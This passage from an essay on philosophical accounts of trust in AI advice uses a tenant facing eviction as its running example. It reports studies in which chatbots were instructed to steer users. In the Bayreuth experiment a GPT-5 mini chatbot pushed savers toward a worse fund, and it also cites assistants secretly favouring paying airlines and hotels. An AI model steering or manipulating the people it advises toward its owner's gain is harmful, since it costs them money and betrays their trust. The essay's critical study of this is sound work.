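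This contradicts Pritchard less directly than it seems to, because Nguyen explains how someone can trust an object, while Pritchard asks whether the object deserves that trust. The tenant could trust a chatbot without question even if it could easily be wrong, and Nguyen would call her gullible if she had come to trust it too readily. Magnus thinks nobody should trust chatbots this way, because belief in what they produce should rest on reflection. That is too strict if it means reflecting on every answer. Nguyen allows that people can examine something first and then stop questioning it, as climbers do with a rope.

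Trust in a chatbot is harder to earn than trust in a climbing rope. Nervous climbers learn to trust their equipment by falling on purpose repeatedly until they relax, and every fall shows them whether the rope holds. A tenant may ask a chatbot a hundred questions and find out whether it was right on only a few of them, so she can become just as relaxed without the evidence. The company may also replace the model without changing the chatbot's name, and someone who has stopped questioning the chatbot may not notice.

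Nguyen's account appeals to researchers because it links trust to checking, which they can observe. But people may skip a check because little is at stake, even if they haven't made up their minds about the source. The account also gives odd results when applied to trust in people. The citizens of Königsberg are said to have timed their day by Immanuel Kant's walks. If they did so without thinking, they trusted him in Nguyen's sense, even though he owed them nothing.

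### Choosing what "trust" should mean

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the disagreement as partly a choice between concepts, and asks which concept of trust it would be best for people to use rather than what trust really is. A good concept should separate trust from mere reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of feelings such as betrayal, and allow for distrust and for cases where people neither trust nor distrust. Both kinds of account can meet these criteria, as their treatment of distrust shows.

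| | Hawley's account | Nguyen's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | You rely on someone to keep a commitment you take them to have | You are disposed not to question whether it will work |
| Distrust | You take them to have a commitment but don't rely on them to keep it | You actively question whether it will work |
| Neither | There is no commitment to keep | You have no settled disposition either way |

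Viehoff finds no concept clearly better, as long as everyone knows which one they are using. Critics such as Ryan and Al fear that people will otherwise talk of trusting AI while keeping the associations that fit only people, and so overestimate what it can do or excuse the company when the AI fails. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, give some reason for this worry. They say users can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person, partly because it converses and calls itself "I", and they argue that this can invite trust it hasn't earned. They were writing about GPT-3.5 and Bard, and later chatbots are much better at conversation.

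Viehoff replies that if AI isn't the kind of thing people can trust, it isn't the kind of thing they can distrust either. They could only decide not to rely on it. Viehoff thinks people need to be able to distrust technology that is hard to understand, that large companies control and that may be hard to avoid. The benefit of being able to distrust AI may outweigh the risk of misplaced trust, though Viehoff admits the effects are hard to predict.

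I am not sure we would lose much. A tenant can call a chatbot unreliable, complain about it and demand that the company fix it without using the word "distrust". But she might lose a way to express that someone has wronged her, and for that she needs to identify who.

### Trusting the people behind the model

Sanford Goldberg suggests that when a designed object fails us, we hold its designers to account. On Philip Nickel's view, as Viehoff describes it, a doctor who gives a diagnostic system discretion over something important can trust the system to do its job, but directs any blame at the designer. Viehoff objects that if the doctor feels betrayed by the designer, it was probably the designer whom the doctor trusted.

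Nguyen doubts that trust in an object is always just trust in its makers. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, and the manufacturer's good intentions don't help. Makers also don't fully understand or control some of the systems they build, including language models. The tenant could correctly believe that a company is honest and careful and still get a wrong deadline from its chatbot.

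Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can trust a company in the full sense. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, explains that Hawley herself was sceptical because she doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Miranda Fricker disagrees, arguing that institutions can have commitments. Fricker seems right about explicit promises. If a company promises that advertisers don't influence its chatbot's advice and then lets landlords pay for favourable answers, it has broken a commitment to the tenant, and she has grounds to complain even if the advice she got was sound.

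An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong deadline, is different because it needn't break any commitment. Few companies promise that every answer will be correct. The tenant can trust a company to keep the promises it makes, test its model properly and be honest about where the model fails. For the deadline itself, she can depend only on the model's reliability on questions of that kind and on any checks she or the company carries out.

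## What relational accounts of trust add

Relational accounts of trust hold that trust depends partly on how the trusted party responds to being relied on. Suppose a tenant tells an adviser at a housing charity that she will file her claim by whatever date the adviser gives her. The adviser now has a reason to check the date again, and if the adviser gets it wrong, she owes the tenant an explanation and some help. A leaflet may list the same date, but it would do so whether or not anyone relied on it.

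On relational accounts, someone who accepts another person's trust takes on obligations to be honest, to look after that person's interests and to answer for what happens. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, calls this acceptance "uptake". Failing to meet these obligations can be a betrayal in Baier's sense.

### Advice as an invitation to trust

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, imagines someone who sees that you need to know the time and tells you it is noon. You slight her if you ignore her without a good reason, such as having seen her bang her watch on a lamp post. You wouldn't slight her by ignoring what she said if you had merely overheard her telling somebody else. Hinchman explains this by arguing that telling someone something is an invitation to trust. The speaker offers her word as a reason to believe it and takes on part of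 the responsibility for the belief. A listener who is later challenged can go back to the speaker for her reasons, and can complain that she misled him if she has none.

Hinchman extends this to advice in *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005). An adviser who invites trust speaks out of care for the person she advises. Trusting her is reasonable by default if there is evidence that her motives aren't purely selfish and no good evidence that she is untrustworthy. She also needs competence, since parents may care enormously about their adult children and still misjudge what is good for them. Too much eagerness to advise counts against an adviser, and Hinchman gives the example of a local eccentric who spent weekend afternoons on a park bench under a "Free Advice" sign.

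Like the man on the bench, a chatbot gives advice to anyone who asks, at any hour. To invite trust in Hinchman's sense, it would also have to intend the tenant to take its word, care how things go for her and take responsibility for what it tells her. An article in The Conversation applies a similar theory to ChatGPT and concludes that it could be a trustworthy speaker only if it could take responsibility for its words. A model can meet part of this requirement, since it can usually give reasons when the tenant challenges it. But it can't compensate her for a lost deposit, and if Pritchard is right that models have no beliefs, it can't sincerely vouch for anything.

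The company might issue the invitation instead. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses a proposal by Green and Michel that an organisation can make assertions through a chatbot it deploys to speak for it, provided it endorses whatever the chatbot produces. Their example is a police department's system. A housing charity could do the same by telling tenants that it stands behind its chatbot's answers. With a general-purpose chatbot, it is often unclear whose word the user is taking.

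Companies also give mixed signals. They build chatbots that converse, apologise and correct themselves, but post a notice under the chat saying that the answers may be wrong. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people argue with chatbots, get frustrated when chatbots are evasive and cite them in discussions. People seem to treat the answers as someone's word despite the notice. Hinchman describes a speaker who hints at something so that the listener gets the message but can't hold the speaker to it. A company that advertises a personal adviser but disclaims the advice does something similar.

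*Thinking Together* (Habgood-Coote, 2024) treats advising as a kind of joint practical thinking, which can happen without anyone giving advice, rather than as an invitation of this sort. This account fits a chatbot that helps the tenant work out what she wants by asking her questions. But thinking together seems to require two thinkers, so the account doesn't avoid the dispute about whether models have minds.

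### Trust in competence and trust in alignment

Researchers can use part of the relational view without settling that dispute. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) separate competence, the ability to do the job, from alignment, which means fitting the user's values and interests. Users can expect either one from the assistant or from its developer.

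| | Assistant | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | It gets the deadline right | It knows how to test a model on tenancy law |
| Alignment | It recommends what is best for the tenant | It doesn't let landlords pay to influence the advice |

An assistant can be competent without being aligned. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, when its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The assistant may still be excellent at finding flights. Misalignment can also be accidental. For example, if developers train a medical assistant on a forum where laypeople swap remedies, it may give advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe.

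Google DeepMind's report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same distinction, but defines "alignment trust" as trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Manzini and colleagues define it in terms of values and interests instead, which makes alignment easier to study. Researchers can check whether an assistant favours hotels that pay to be recommended, but they can't observe a model's motives and may doubt that it has any.

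The easier definition leaves out much of what makes trust relational. A chatbot could match the tenant's interests by luck, or because the tenant's interests happen to coincide with the company's this year. Hinchman points out that someone can do exactly what you trusted them to do and still betray you. This applies here to the company, though perhaps not to the model. Manzini and colleagues partly allow for this by also requiring developers to have suitable motives and commitments.

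### Trust in the people behind the AI

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that trust is a moral relationship that carries obligations of honesty, commitment, responsiveness and respect. They object to treating trustworthiness as a property that a system gets by passing audits and meeting standards. In their view, trust in AI is really trust in relationships "mediated by AI". When the tenant uses a chatbot, she enters an indirect relationship with its developers, the company that offers it and the lawmakers who regulate it. If they design it to encourage over-reliance, they are the ones who fail to respect her.

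Amugongo and colleagues draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Their four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means explaining publicly why a system works as it does and what values it reflects. They apply these principles to an imagined system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would help decide what counts as success, such as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without delays in treatment. If an update made the advice worse, the developers would restore the last reliable version.

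These proposals are sensible, but Amugongo and colleagues illustrate them with scenarios rather than testing them. It is also unclear how the proposals would work for a general chatbot that people around the world ask about all kinds of subjects. A developer could consult tenants' associations about housing advice, but it would have to do the same for every other subject and country, and the groups might disagree.

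### What researchers would ask differently

Accuracy-based measures, including RAIR and RSR, depend on whether the advice was right. A researcher who takes a relational view would also ask whose interests the advice served. If the tenant's chatbot recommends a law firm, it matters whether the firm paid for the recommendation, even if the firm is good.

The researcher would also ask who is accountable for any harm, and how the chatbot responded to the tenant's vulnerability. A tenant who mentions that she will be homeless on Friday is easier to frighten or sell to than one who is just curious. Finally, the researcher would look at what happened after a mistake, such as whether anyone told her about it and whether the next tenant got the same wrong date.

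One reason research has neglected such questions, according to Manzini and colleagues, is that most empirical studies take place in controlled settings and look at the technology in isolation from the people who develop it. When researchers write the advice themselves, no company has anything to gain from it.

### A chatbot with a fund to sell

The best evidence on whose interests advice serves comes from the University of Bayreuth. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people set up a savings plan and choose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. What someone ends up with is:

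final value = (payment − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

With payments of 50 units, the first fund gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 times market growth and the second gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. With payments of 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. Market growth is the same for both funds, so which one is better depends only on the payment, whatever the market does and however much risk the saver likes. The first fund is better below about 67 units and the second above it.

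Savers fixed their payment before they saw the exact fees. Some then chose a fund alone. Others first chatted with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one randomly picked fund. A third group used the same kind of chatbot, but the researchers presented it as the bank's. They told these savers that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus if the saver chose a particular fund, without saying which. The remaining savers chatted with a human adviser who earned £2.50 if the saver chose a particular fund, and they also knew about the bonus.

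Without advice, 64% of savers chose the better fund. The table shows how many did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, no bank mentioned | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Layperson on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot was competent enough to give good advice. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials. It would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark, yet it could leave savers much worse off than no advice at all. Even among savers with larger payments, the share who chose well fell from 88% without advice to about 48% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

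Savers whom the chatbot steered towards the worse fund also had trouble noticing this. They rated their satisfaction at about 3.75 out of 5, compared with about 4 for those it steered towards the better one.

Telling savers about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The estimate for savers steered towards the worse fund is consistent with the disclosure having protected up to about 9% of them, but not many more. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which labelling products as sponsored didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's success in selling them. The Bayreuth disclosure was vague, though, and a message that the bank earns more from this particular fund might have worked better.

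The comparison with human advisers is harder to interpret. Savers who talked to laypeople also knew about the bonus, and the advice influenced them less. But another model, which read the chats without being told which advisers were human, rated the AI's advice as more persuasive, so savers may not have been more suspicious of people. The researchers also tested the different kinds of advice on different days. The professionals advised only 200 savers, and when they promoted the worse fund, they did about as much harm as the chatbot.

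A conflict of interest is one cause of inaccurate advice, and ordinary measures would pick it up over many decisions. But about half of the savers with the bank's chatbot got the right recommendation only because the draw happened to favour the better fund. Their advice was as accurate as an honest adviser's, yet it would have become bad as soon as the bank had more to gain from the other fund. Someone who knew whose interests the chatbot served could have predicted this. A saver who later learned about the instruction could also complain about how the bank had treated her, even though she lost nothing.

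Who is responsible for such advice depends on the law and on what the chatbot recommends. According to Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot in the European Union that recommends a particular fund based on an investor's circumstances would generally count as giving investment advice. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, as it would if an employee gave the advice. If the chatbot recommends only a provider, this duty may not apply. The EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not to say whose interests it serves. Greubel and colleagues suggest screening recommendations for products that are always worse than an equivalent one, which would protect people who ignore disclosures.

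### Advisers who share a decision or a value

People may also judge an adviser by whether it shares their values. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues had 121 people in the US and UK fill in a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay in and prepare a work presentation. For someone who values kindness above achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

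| Adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason given | Chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Friendship lasts better if you don't overstretch yourself | 40% |

The last column shows how often people picked each adviser as the one they would want to ask. Park and colleagues suggest that people like to hear an alternative that appeals to their values. If they're right, this is encouraging, because it means people want more from an adviser than agreement.

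A simpler explanation is that people ignored the reasons and picked whichever recommendation they liked. The "decision" was the option that a person's questionnaire answers favoured, and nobody asked what they would actually do. Two of the advisers recommended that option and the third recommended the other. If people ignored the reasons and preferred the other option 40% of the time, they would have chosen the third adviser that often and split the rest about equally between the first two, which is almost exactly what happened. The first two advisers differed only in their reasons, and people had no detectable preference between them. A fourth adviser, sharing neither the decision nor the reasons, would have distinguished the explanations. The researchers wrote replies for one but didn't show them to participants.

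Shared reasons may also matter less than people think, since moral advice seems to influence people no more with reasons than without them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) adds evidence that people found advice plausible because they had followed it, rather than following it because they found it plausible.

In the second half of their study, which gave a clearer result, Park and colleagues asked people which of the advisers, if any, they would use for new tasks, such as responding to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. People turned down all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. When an adviser would draft a reply to a friend for them to review, they turned down all three 27% of the time. People sometimes turned down even an adviser that agreed with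 both their decision and their reasons. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people want more from an AI before they let it act than before they ask its opinion.

### Kind words and apologies

Chatbots can show many of the signs that people use to judge whether someone cares. Masotti asks readers to imagine breaking down on a deserted road, where one stranger offers help with a warm smile and a worried tone and another offers the same help in a monotone. Most people would trust the first stranger more, which is often sensible because people who show compassion usually feel some. But a chatbot can produce sympathetic words for a tenant facing eviction whether or not it or its maker cares about her. The words may comfort her, but they are little evidence that the company will act in her interest.

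Apologies raise a similar problem. Masotti cites evidence that people forgive more readily when an apology shows guilt, because guilt suggests that the person won't repeat the offence. In *Chatbot Apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots aren't the kind of agents that can apologise, since an apology expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust. A chatbot that apologises to the tenant for a wrong deadline may still give the next tenant the same deadline.

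Unlike the chatbot, the company can correct the error, warn other people who received the same date, and pay for losses the error caused. The January 2024 experiment on obscure facts showed that trust falls after an assistant makes mistakes, but nobody tried to repair that trust. Researchers could compare an apology from the chatbot with a correction from the company, and see whether people rely on the next answer only when they have reason to.

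### The risk of mistaking a service for a friend

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's intentions, from social trust, which rests on laws and safeguards that make behaviour predictable. You may trust a friend because you know her, but you trust an airline to provide a rested pilot because rules require it. People already confuse the two kinds of trust when dealing with companies, and Schneier expects chatbots to make this worse because they converse naturally. He thinks people will treat them as friends when they are "double agents" that also work for their owners. A chatbot may recommend an airline because its fare is the best or because the airline paid for the recommendation.

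On this view, telling people that trust in AI is a relationship seems like a mistake. Defenders can reply that they mean a relationship with the people and firms behind the model, as Amugongo and colleagues say explicitly. Schneier's own remedies support that reply. He wants laws that bind companies instead of the AI, and he wants companies that run personal assistants to have a legal duty to act in the user's best interests, like the duty a doctor or lawyer has. That duty is relational, but it is professional and doesn't require friendship, as with the loyalty the tenant's solicitor owes her.

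The reply defends the theory better than it prevents misunderstanding. Someone who reads that she has a "moral relationship" with AI may well think of the chatbot rather than the company's directors. It would be safer to state the obligation and who has it, for instance that the company must not take money from landlords to change the chatbot's advice.

Some philosophers go further and argue that people shouldn't have to trust organisations whose motives they can't know. Manzini and colleagues call their alternative confidence, or "assured reliance", which rests on things like professional standards, certification and law. The more assurance the tenant has, the less she needs to trust. Assurance seems the better aim for a company with millions of users and its own interests to protect. Relational accounts can still help decide what the assurances should cover.

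### Whether researchers can measure any of this

Honesty, care and answerability sound too vague to measure, but researchers can already measure some of their effects. The Bayreuth experiment provides a simple measure of steering:

steering = share choosing well when the chatbot promotes the better option − share choosing well when it promotes the worse one

The figure was 53 points for the neutral chatbot and 55 for the bank's, so the disclosure did not reduce it. The result shows how much power an adviser has over people, which matters if its interests conflict with theirs, but it doesn't show how often companies use that power.

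| Question | Measures that exist | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose interests did the advice serve? | Steering, with and without disclosure | Regular tests of commercial chatbots for paid or biased recommendations |
| Who answers for harm? | Legal analysis of particular cases | Whether users know whom to complain to, and what happens when they do |
| How did it treat the user's vulnerability? | Comparisons of warm and neutral styles | Whether advice changes when the user seems frightened or desperate |
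| What happened after an error? | Trust ratings before and after mistakes | How often companies correct errors and tell the people affected |

Several of the missing measures are about companies, so no experiment on users could supply them. Manzini and colleagues call for evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation that makes it, and oversight by outside bodies. An auditor could count how many of 100 reported errors the company had fixed. Part of the objection still stands, because a company might fix all 100 only to avoid bad publicity. The tenant would be just as well protected, but the count wouldn't be evidence that anyone cared about her.

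### What the accounts have contributed so far

Relational accounts have so far contributed good questions but few findings of their own. The Bayreuth experiment is the strongest evidence that alignment matters separately from competence, but it builds on research by economists into human advisers who earn commission, and those economists were studying whose interests advice serves long before chatbots existed. Hinchman, Manzini and colleagues, and Amugongo and colleagues make philosophical arguments and present no experiments to support them.

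Relational accounts also work better as standards for companies than as descriptions of how people behave. If people trusted advisers as these accounts say they should, savers would have become more cautious when they learned that a bank stood to gain, but they didn't detectably do so. Yet in the study of romantic partners and AI programs, feeling cared for mattered more to people than the adviser's ability. People may therefore respond to signs of care, which a company can produce very cheaply, while paying little attention to whose interests the adviser serves.
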